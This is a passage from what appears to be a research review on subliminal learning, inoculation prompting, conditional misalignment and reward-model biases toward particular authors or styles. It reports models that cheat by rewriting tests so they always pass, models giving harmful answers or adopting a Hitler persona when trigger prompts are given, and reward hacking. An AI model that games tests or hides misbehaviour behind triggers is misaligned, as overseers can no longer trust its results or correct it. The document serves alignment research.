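The less visible route is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. A model can pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, for example.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
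3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The student model trains on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student says "cat" far more often than before. This is context distillation with a filter so strict that nothing in the remaining text refers to cats.

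*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activations, which the teacher's system prompt sets. Students acquired almost none of the trait when the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was writing, but they did acquire it when the researchers added the direction without any system prompt.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. The trait transferred best with a medium-sized add-on and did not transfer when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the student's system prompt. The table shows how often a Qwen student with a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves under different system prompts, with the add-on size held fixed. The original model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

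| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT-style prompt | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

One system prompt says that the model is Qwen and the other that it is ChatGPT. Neither mentions wolves, yet the preference is strong only when the test prompt matches the training prompt. In the experiments that used Qwen's prompt, switching off the add-on at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

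Azarbal and colleagues trained other base models partly to test this explanation. They reasoned that a purely subliminal effect would not transfer from GPT-4o-mini to a different model. For every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the full explanation. It may still have contributed for GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

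The amount of data also suggests that the visible reasoning is the explanation. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists of numbers per student, nearly 70 times the number of coding solutions. The comparison is rough because a coding solution is much longer than a list of numbers. But a third of the solutions openly state an intention to pass the tests, and that probably had some effect.

### Inoculation prompting

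Inoculation prompting reverses context distillation. The developer takes answers that show an unwanted trait, trains the model on them with a prompt that requests the trait, and removes the prompt after training. Two teams described the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to a set of maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and then removed the prompt after training, the model answered in capitals but in English. When they used a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without the capitals.

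They explain this by how surprising the trait is during training. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 2% of the time without the extra prompt and 90% of the time with it. The loss for choosing Spanish is 3.9 without the prompt and 0.11 with it. The push on the model's score for Spanish is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of Spanish, and the prompt lowers 1 − p from 0.98 to 0.10. Training therefore pushes the model much less to change its general habits when the prompt already makes Spanish likely.

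Other results fit this explanation. A prompt worked only if it described the trait, while a similarly worded placebo had no effect. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the better it prevented that trait when used in training. In one of their four settings, training prompts that asked for code that works only on the provided tests reduced reward hacking without much loss of the skills they wanted the model to learn.

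Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful in unrelated situations. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, may also start giving dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, including writing insecure code.

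Recontextualization, a later method by Azarbal's team, changes the prompt in the same direction but starts with better answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says the model writes answers under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour and is then trained on them under one that permits it.

| Sampling prompt | Training prompt | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for cheating, then a filter keeps honest answers | Plain | More cheating than if the prompt is kept |
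| Asks for cheating, then a filter keeps honest answers | Same as in sampling | Less cheating than before training |
| No added request, answers show the trait | Asks for the trait | Trait much weaker without the prompt |
| Discourages bad behaviour | Permits it | Model resists it even when permitted |

In each case, the effect of training depends on how well the training prompt accounts for the answer. If the answer looks more suspicious than you would expect from the prompt, the model shifts towards the suspicious behaviour. If the prompt's instructions call for worse behaviour than the answer shows, the model shifts away from that worse behaviour.

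This also affects one of the more striking comparisons in the reward-hacker experiment. Azarbal and colleagues report that training on honest solutions with the prompt removed produced nearly as much cheating as normal training on solutions that all cheated. But normal training kept the prompt that asked for cheating, so it was a form of inoculation and probably held cheating down. Cheating rose the most when they trained on cheating solutions with the prompt removed. A reader objected to the comparison on similar grounds.

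### The trait returns under similar prompts

An inoculated model can still show the trait when it is given the training prompt again. When the trait is harmful behaviour, Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and they found that even prompts loosely related to the training prompt can trigger it.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions included a request for a distinctive answer format. When a question about the trained model's name included the same request, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers.

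The team then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, far above the 31% without inoculation. (One of the ten runs failed to suppress the persona, and the team left it out of the later tests.)

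The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, at rates from 0% to 90% depending on the training run. So did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which says the opposite of the inoculation prompt. Broadly harmful answers followed the same pattern more weakly, making up 11% of answers without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the inoculation prompt was restored.

These results depend on the wording of the inoculation prompt. A second prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, suppressed the persona in every run. Only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

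Some of the triggers for the insecure-code models were innocent. After inoculation with the "malicious, evil" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers when told it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor a model trained on secure code did this under the same prompt.

Mixing in good data can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations, without inoculation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were harmful in the standard test, but 25.0% were harmful when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 2.1% and 43.3%.

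Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which prompts act as triggers. They inoculated Qwen 2.5 7B with the same "malicious, evil" prompt on five sets of bad advice. On average, 1.2% of answers were harmful with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. That prompt is an open request for malice, so the second figure is less surprising than the results with innocent prompts.

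The trait returned more often on test prompts where the model's internal state just before answering was closer to its average state in training, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For similarity between the texts of the prompts, the correlation was 0.67. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for internal states and −0.24 for text. Reading a prompt is therefore a poor way to tell whether it will trigger the trait. The evidence is only correlational, though, and comes from two sizes of Qwen model.

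### When the sampling and training prompts match

Inoculation has worked better in at least one commercial setting. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers used it during reinforcement learning to reduce emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The company has started using the method to train Claude. The researchers used the same inoculation prompt to generate answers and to train on them. When they instead added the prompt to existing answers, misalignment remained, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent.

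To approximate the matched arrangement, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the prompt kept. When the model was tested with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful, compared with 21.6% after training on answers from Qwen3-32B. Training on GPT-4.1's own answers also removed the harmful behaviour under prompts similar or opposite to the original. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

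DeepSeek-V3.1 gave harmful answers under the inoculation prompt 18.4% of the time after training on wrong answers that Qwen had written without reasoning. The rate fell to 6.3% when Qwen reasoned before answering but the reasoning was removed from the training data, and to 3.1% when the reasoning was kept.

Reasoning had a different role here than in the reward-hacker experiment, where it apparently spread the bad behaviour. Qwen's reasoning could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer, which gave the bad answer a harmless motive. GPT-4o-mini's reasoning showed an interest in passing faulty tests, and once the team had removed the prompt, nothing in the request explained that interest.

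### Attempts to narrow the trigger

One improvement is to also train the model on some good answers without the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied datasets in which 95% of the answers combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. They used the inoculation prompt for those answers and various ordinary prompts for the clean 5%, which they repeated until it made up a quarter of training. Across six combinations of models and traits, the resulting models showed the unwanted trait less often under unrelated prompts than models trained with plain inoculation, and kept more of the wanted trait.

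Mistakenly sorting a mixed answer as clean, and so training on it under an ordinary prompt, substantially increased the unwanted trait. Inoculating a clean answer by mistake did little harm, so a developer who is unsure about an answer should inoculate it.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English prompt with a new token, which they train for the purpose and remove before release. This stops users from bringing the trait back by typing a plain-English request like the one used in training. The method worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment. Their analysis of the model's activations suggests that the harmful behaviour is still there, but tied to an input that users can't enter.

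A learned token doesn't always contain the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested one that stood for a kind of quarantine. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 under the default prompt, 0.51 with a quarantine cue, 0.43 with a simulation cue and 0.38 with a sandbox cue. Negating the inoculation prompt often produced the bad behaviour too, though results varied widely between training runs.

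### What an outcome filter misses

A filter can also fail by checking the wrong outcome. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a program, and gave it access to the file that tested the program. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, the model had cheated, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed.

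Models trained to imitate this data almost never cheated at first. Reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test then brought out the cheating, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

A better filter would have caught those solutions, since a program can check the arithmetic exactly. Azarbal and colleagues' data is harder to clean because its final answers were already honest. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating was near zero after imitation. Azarbal and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so a stray cheating solution among the 146 is less likely to have caused their result.

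Traces of the prompt can remain in the data even when the student doesn't seem to learn from them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applies a method that searches for the prompt behind a set of answers. The method approximately recovered the teacher's prompt from subliminal-learning data, including datasets that had hardly changed the student, as with two Llama-3 students. A student that behaves normally is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean, because a different model or training method might pick up the traces.

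Filtering answers by outcome leaves some traces of the prompt that produced them. If a developer has to sample under a bad prompt, the evidence so far favours keeping that prompt during training. The finished model then needs testing with the same prompt and with others that put it in a similar internal state, because a test with no system prompt could miss the behaviour entirely.

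## Do reward models learn who wrote the answer?

A classifier can find traces in an answer of the model and prompt that produced it, but a reward model doesn't necessarily use all of them. Several studies have found that reward models' scores vary with which model wrote the answer. The effect is often small, and part of it is justified because some models write better answers. There is much less evidence about the effect of the prompt.

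### Counterfactual memorisation

Verhoeven and colleagues studied what reward models memorise from human preferences. They compared how a reward model ranks a pair after training on it with how it ranks the same pair when it has never seen it:

CM = average P(y⁺ beats y⁻) with the pair in training − average P(y⁺ beats y⁻) with the pair held out

CM is counterfactual memorisation, and P is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the reward model's scores. To estimate the two averages, they trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They held out all of a person's pairs together so that a reward model couldn't learn that person's tastes from their other ratings.

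A pair with probabilities of 0.95 in training and 0.80 held out has the same CM, 0.15, as a pair with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.20, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

The study used two datasets. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people. In the first turn of each conversation, people rated up to four answers from a pool of 21 models. In later turns, both answers came from the model whose answer was rated highest in the first turn. The second dataset is the English-language part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of its answers, so a reward model can't use the author's identity to predict the label.

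The team recorded which models wrote each pair, how strongly the user preferred the winner, and 84 features of each answer, such as its length and politeness. They then trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation measures from these features. To find the average contribution of each group of features, they used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The table shows the four largest groups for PRISM. The figures are useful only for comparing the groups.

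| Feature group | Pair in training | Pair held out | Difference (CM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The identity of the model that wrote each answer contributed the most in every column. The reward models had in effect learned a ranking of the 21 models and applied it to new pairs. When the user preferred the answer from the lower-ranked model, the reward models usually got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

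In an invented example, a pair that fits the ranking has a probability of 0.95 when it is in the training data and 0.80 when it is held out, while a pair that contradicts the ranking has 0.75 and 0.30. The second pair's CM is 0.45, three times the first pair's 0.15, because the reward model has to memorise it as an exception. The reward models treated length similarly, favouring longer answers in new pairs and memorising the cases where the user preferred the shorter one.

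Measuring importance by how much variation each feature explains on its own gives a different order. The authors' identities explained 27% of the variation in the training probabilities, 12% in the held-out probabilities and only 2% in CM, while the strength of the user's preference explained 36%, 30% and 21%. Identity therefore seems to matter for memorisation mainly in combination with other features.

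The study probably overstates how much a typical reward model memorises. The team trained for three passes over the data to make memorisation visible, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one. Their estimates are also noisy, with only five held-out runs per pair, and they describe the results as associations rather than causes. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions.

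In Community Alignment, where the answers being compared never differ in who wrote them, the reward models memorised something about the raters instead. The pairs that stood out came from people with at most a secondary education. These users' English was no worse than other users' and they discussed similar topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The reward models were never given this information directly, so they must have learned it from these users' requests and choices.

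### A fair guess or a shortcut

The reward models ranked the language models that wrote the answers in PRISM much as users did. The rank correlation (τ) was 0.81 to 0.85, which means they put more than 90% of pairs in the same order as users. Recognising which model wrote an answer is therefore partly a fair way to guess which answer is better.

Suppose people prefer author A's answers to author B's 75% of the time, so the odds on A are 3 to 1 before anyone reads the answers. If the text of a particular pair favours B by 4 to 1, the combined odds on A are 3 to 4, or a 43% chance, and a well-calibrated reward model picks B. A reward model that overrates A by starting from odds of 9 to 1 would give A a 69% chance and pick the worse answer.

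A policy trained with the reward model can exploit even an accurate clue, as with the invented phrase "it is worth checking". It can raise its score by imitating A's style without improving its answers.

One way to find an unfair preference is to compare a reward model's treatment of an author with people's. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, did this with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other:

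P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O) / 400))

Here O is the model under suspicion and R is a reference model. The reward model's own win rate for O, written P̂, is the average of σ( r(x, y_O) − r(x, y_R) ) over many requests. The mismatch is

mismatch = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

If people prefer O 40% of the time and the reward model prefers it 80% of the time, the mismatch is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. The five reward models in the study had mismatches from 0.162 to 0.639 for Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO against GPT-4o-mini. This was the worst pair the team found, so these figures don't show how large the mismatch usually is.

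To correct the bias, they had both models answer 20,000 requests and found how many points to add to Gemma's scores to make its overall win rate match the Elo prediction. They relabelled the pairs with the adjusted scores and trained each reward model on the new labels. As a control, they trained each one on its own unadjusted labels. The table shows accuracy (%) on the chat section of RM-Bench, a test that varies the style and length of answers.

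| Reward model | Mismatch | Before | Unadjusted labels | Adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 73.9 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 63.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 60.2 |

The most biased reward model gained the most and the least biased one hardly changed, which suggests that the preference for Gemma was causing errors on other answers too. But the reward models may not have learned to recognise Gemma itself. Zhu and colleagues note that the overrated models had all gone through preference optimisation, which may have trained them to write answers with the features that reward models score highly.

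A low mismatch doesn't show that a reward model's scores depend on what the answers say. In the example with authors A and B, a reward model could ignore the text and always give A 1.10 points more than B. Its win rate for A would be 75% and its mismatch would be zero. The measure detects when a model overrates or underrates an author overall, but not when it relies too heavily on an accurate estimate of the author's quality. The correction has a similar limit, because it moves all of one author's scores by the same amount, regardless of how good each answer is.

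Pairs in which one model wrote both answers are a better test of that reliance. In PRISM, the reward models did worse on these pairs, especially the ones they had trained on. We would expect this if they normally relied on the author, although two answers from one model may also be harder to tell apart. The 21 models that wrote PRISM's answers appear in both the training and the held-out pairs, so we can't tell from the study how its reward models would treat an unfamiliar author. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend leaving some authors out of training in future benchmarks.

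### Rewards for a familiar style

A reward model could also favour a style that several authors share. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how typical an answer is of a particular language model, whoever wrote it. They calculated the answer's average log-probability per byte under that model, then subtracted the median for nine other models:

s_m(x, y) = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

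Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) − median of s(x, y) under the other nine models

A positive Δs_m means the answer is more typical of model m than of the other models. Like the score learned from a fixed pair of authors, Δs_m compares the answer's log-probabilities under different models.

Fein and colleagues compared this measure with the scores of five reward models on 4,800 answers that 24 models wrote to 2,400 requests. The rank correlation, ignoring its sign and averaged over the ten language models, was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the reward model. For every reward model, some language models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Squaring these figures suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

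The paper concludes that style contaminates the rewards, but the experiment didn't hold quality fixed. If one of the ten models writes better than the others, answers that resemble its writing may deserve higher scores. The correlations also combine answers to different requests, so they may partly reflect which requests tend to get high-scoring answers. Comparing the two answers to each request would remove this second problem.

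### Preference for the base model's answers

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called its base model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its close relatives higher than other reward models did. The study compared how highly reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen ranked eight models' answers to the same 977 requests.

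Answer quality can't easily explain this difference because all the reward models scored the same answers. If Qwen's answers were better, the Llama-based reward models should have ranked them just as highly. Malik and colleagues describe the preference as slight but statistically significant.

It also remained when they separated the reward models by training data. But reward models trained on Tülu's preference data, which includes Tülu's own answers, favoured Tülu more than those trained on another dataset.

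The reward models may share their base model's preferences without recognising its writing. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

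Before any instruction training, the base models assigned probabilities to the words in the same pattern. The difference in rewards also persisted when Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same preference data. A single word has almost no writing style, so a reward model inherits at least some preferences from its base model without any clue to who wrote the text.

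How well a reward model matches the policy can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from one Tülu model and, separately, to train that model with PPO. The table shows average scores on two different sets of benchmarks, so only figures within a column are comparable. It omits reward models trained on different requests from those used in PPO, and three weak ones the team included for comparison.

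| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (nine reward models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama (three reward models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Tülu model scored 54.1 before PPO, so the Llama-based reward models barely improved it, even though they were better at picking from its existing answers. Perhaps PPO pushed Tülu towards a style that these reward models favoured. The team didn't test this explanation, and the two groups of reward models may differ in other ways.

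### Judges and their students

LLM judges can also favour a student model because it learned from answers written by the judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for this bias. The judge may be the same model that wrote the training answers, a descendant or ancestor of it, or another member of its family.

The main experiment tested the first form. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team then trained separate student models, copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers. The students started without instruction training, so they wouldn't already have learned another chat model's habits. The three larger models then judged the students against each other.

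Let WR(i, j) be the percentage of comparisons that student i wins when model j is the judge. The leakage score for student i is the difference between its win rate from its own teacher and its average win rate from both teachers, divided by that average:

( WR(i, i) − A ) / A, where A = ( WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ) / 2

The final score averages this over the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other teacher, the score is 20%. The table averages results from the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

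| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students (%) | Qwen 2.5 14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The highest single score was 37.1%, for the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard. If the two judges were equally biased, each would have given its own student about 69% of the wins. The smallest student models showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suggest this is because small models mostly pick up repeated surface features such as format. Leakage also grew with the share of training answers that came from the teacher.

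The score doesn't show which judge is biased. If the two students' win rates add up to 100%, a judge that raises one student's win rate by ten points lowers the other's by ten. The score therefore depends on how much the judges disagree, and it would be high even if one of them were fair. Gemini is involved in both large results, so its preferences may differ from those of the other two. Comparing the students' win rates with human preferences would show which judge was wrong.

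The judges also don't seem to recognise their own students' answers. Li and colleagues tested whether they could, and describe the leakage as hard for judges to detect. They found the leakage mainly on subjective questions, where a judge's own preferences can affect its ratings more.

### One author and two prompts

These results are about authors. To test whether reward models respond to the prompt behind an answer, a study has to keep the author the same and change the prompt. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs this way, with Gemini 3 Flash writing both answers to each question. Its prompt for the chosen answer listed what a particular user wanted, and its prompt for the rejected answer told it to avoid those points. As in RLCD, the prompt decided the label, though here people also checked the answers and had the faulty ones rewritten.

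Human ratings suggest that the prompts mostly had the intended effect. The chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and the rejected ones about 1.5. On factuality, relevance and helpfulness, the chosen answers scored 4.9 to 5.0 and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether style predicted the label. One simple classifier used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". Another used five measurements, including sentence length and punctuation. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy in any of the three subject areas, so they separated the answers less cleanly than a linear classifier in *More is Less* separated GPT-4o's answers from another model's.

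They also had another model paraphrase every answer, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, within the margin of error. They conclude that the reward models responded to meaning rather than surface style.

The paraphrasing test is the stronger of the two. On the original wording, the six reward models were right only 59.5% to 68.0% of the time, about as often as a style classifier with 65% accuracy. The classifiers were also very simple, and a language model that read the whole answer might detect more traces of the prompt, just as the one in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* detected more traces of the author.

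Neither test shows what happens when a reward model trains on data labelled by the prompt. All six reward models were trained on other datasets, which were not particularly likely to teach them to associate these prompts' traces with better answers. A reward model trained on the 2,830 pairs might well learn that association. Paraphrasing would also miss traces in the content, such as which topics an answer covers and in what order.

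*RewardBench 2* provides indirect evidence about prompts. Some incorrect answers in its factuality section were ordinary model mistakes, while others came from models with a system prompt asking for subtle errors. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. The reward models may have responded to traces of the system prompt, or the deliberate errors may have been more obvious.

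The same experiment gives some evidence that reward models don't rely heavily on who wrote an answer. The test was not clearly easier or harder when all four answers to a question came from one model than when they came from different models. If the reward models had relied mainly on a ranking of authors, mixing authors should have made a difference, at least if the higher-ranked authors were also more accurate. Reward models may therefore depend less on authorship when one answer is plainly wrong than they do for the looser preferences in PRISM.

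### A direct test for traces of the prompt

None of these studies tries to predict the prompt behind an answer from a reward model's scores or internal states. The closest result is the small bonus that a Skywork reward model gave to answers under the demographic prompt that had produced them, but that reward model could read the prompt. A direct test would hide the prompt, keep the author and the rated quality the same, and vary only the principle:

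1. One model answers each request twice, once under an honesty principle and once under a helpfulness principle.
2. Raters who can't see the principles score the answers, and the researchers keep the pairs with equal scores.
3. The reward model scores both answers in each pair, without seeing the principles.
4. The researchers calculate the average of r(x, y_honesty) − r(x, y_helpfulness).

If the principle doesn't affect the reward model's scores, the average difference should be close to zero. If the differences had a standard deviation of 2 points, 1,600 pairs would give a standard error of 0.05. A gap of 0.2 points would then be clear, even though it would only raise the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 55%.

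UltraFeedback records the principle behind each answer, but each answer to a given request comes from a different model. Researchers would need to collect new answers to compare two principles using the same request and model.

A gap could still reflect real quality that the raters missed. Ratings are noisy, so if honest answers are better on average, an honest answer that ties with a helpful one was probably slightly underrated relative to it and deserves a slightly higher reward.

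Comparing two reward models trained on the same answers would help with this problem. One would use labels based on the principle, and the other would use labels from raters who couldn't see it. Any quality difference missed in the test pairs would affect both models, so a much larger gap in the first would suggest that it had learned to reward the principle. Yang and colleagues' data for RLCD and RLCD-Rescore already has this structure.

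The researchers could also edit answers to find out which traces matter. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Because the model had rewritten both versions, signs of rewriting were less likely to distinguish them. They did this for five features and asked people to compare 100 pairs for each.

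Across the five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. In the reward models' training data, people had only slightly preferred jargon, choosing the answer that had it over one that didn't 54.4% of the time. Yet on the edited pairs for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues could test a prompt's traces the same way, by adding phrases such as "I guess" and "perhaps" to an answer and then removing them.

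Looking inside the reward model requires more care, because its internal state could contain information about the prompt that has no effect on the score. Fein and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. They average the reward model's final internal state, h, over answers with a feature and over answers without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents the feature. They then remove that direction:

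h_new = h − (p · h) p

Most reward models calculate the score as w · h plus a constant, where w is a fixed set of weights. Removing p from h therefore changes the score by −(w · p)(p · h). If w · p is zero, the reward model may still represent the feature, but p doesn't affect the score.

This method worked fairly well for length. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same request from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, Fein and colleagues consider sensitivity to a model's style too complex for such a simple correction, and the traces a prompt leaves may be just as complex.

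With two principles, removing the direction p would always close the average reward gap between the two groups of answers used to find it, so a closed gap alone would prove nothing. A more useful check would be the reward model's accuracy on human-labelled pairs in which both answers came from the same prompt. If accuracy fell, p also carried information about quality. If it stayed the same, the reward model had probably been rewarding the prompt itself.
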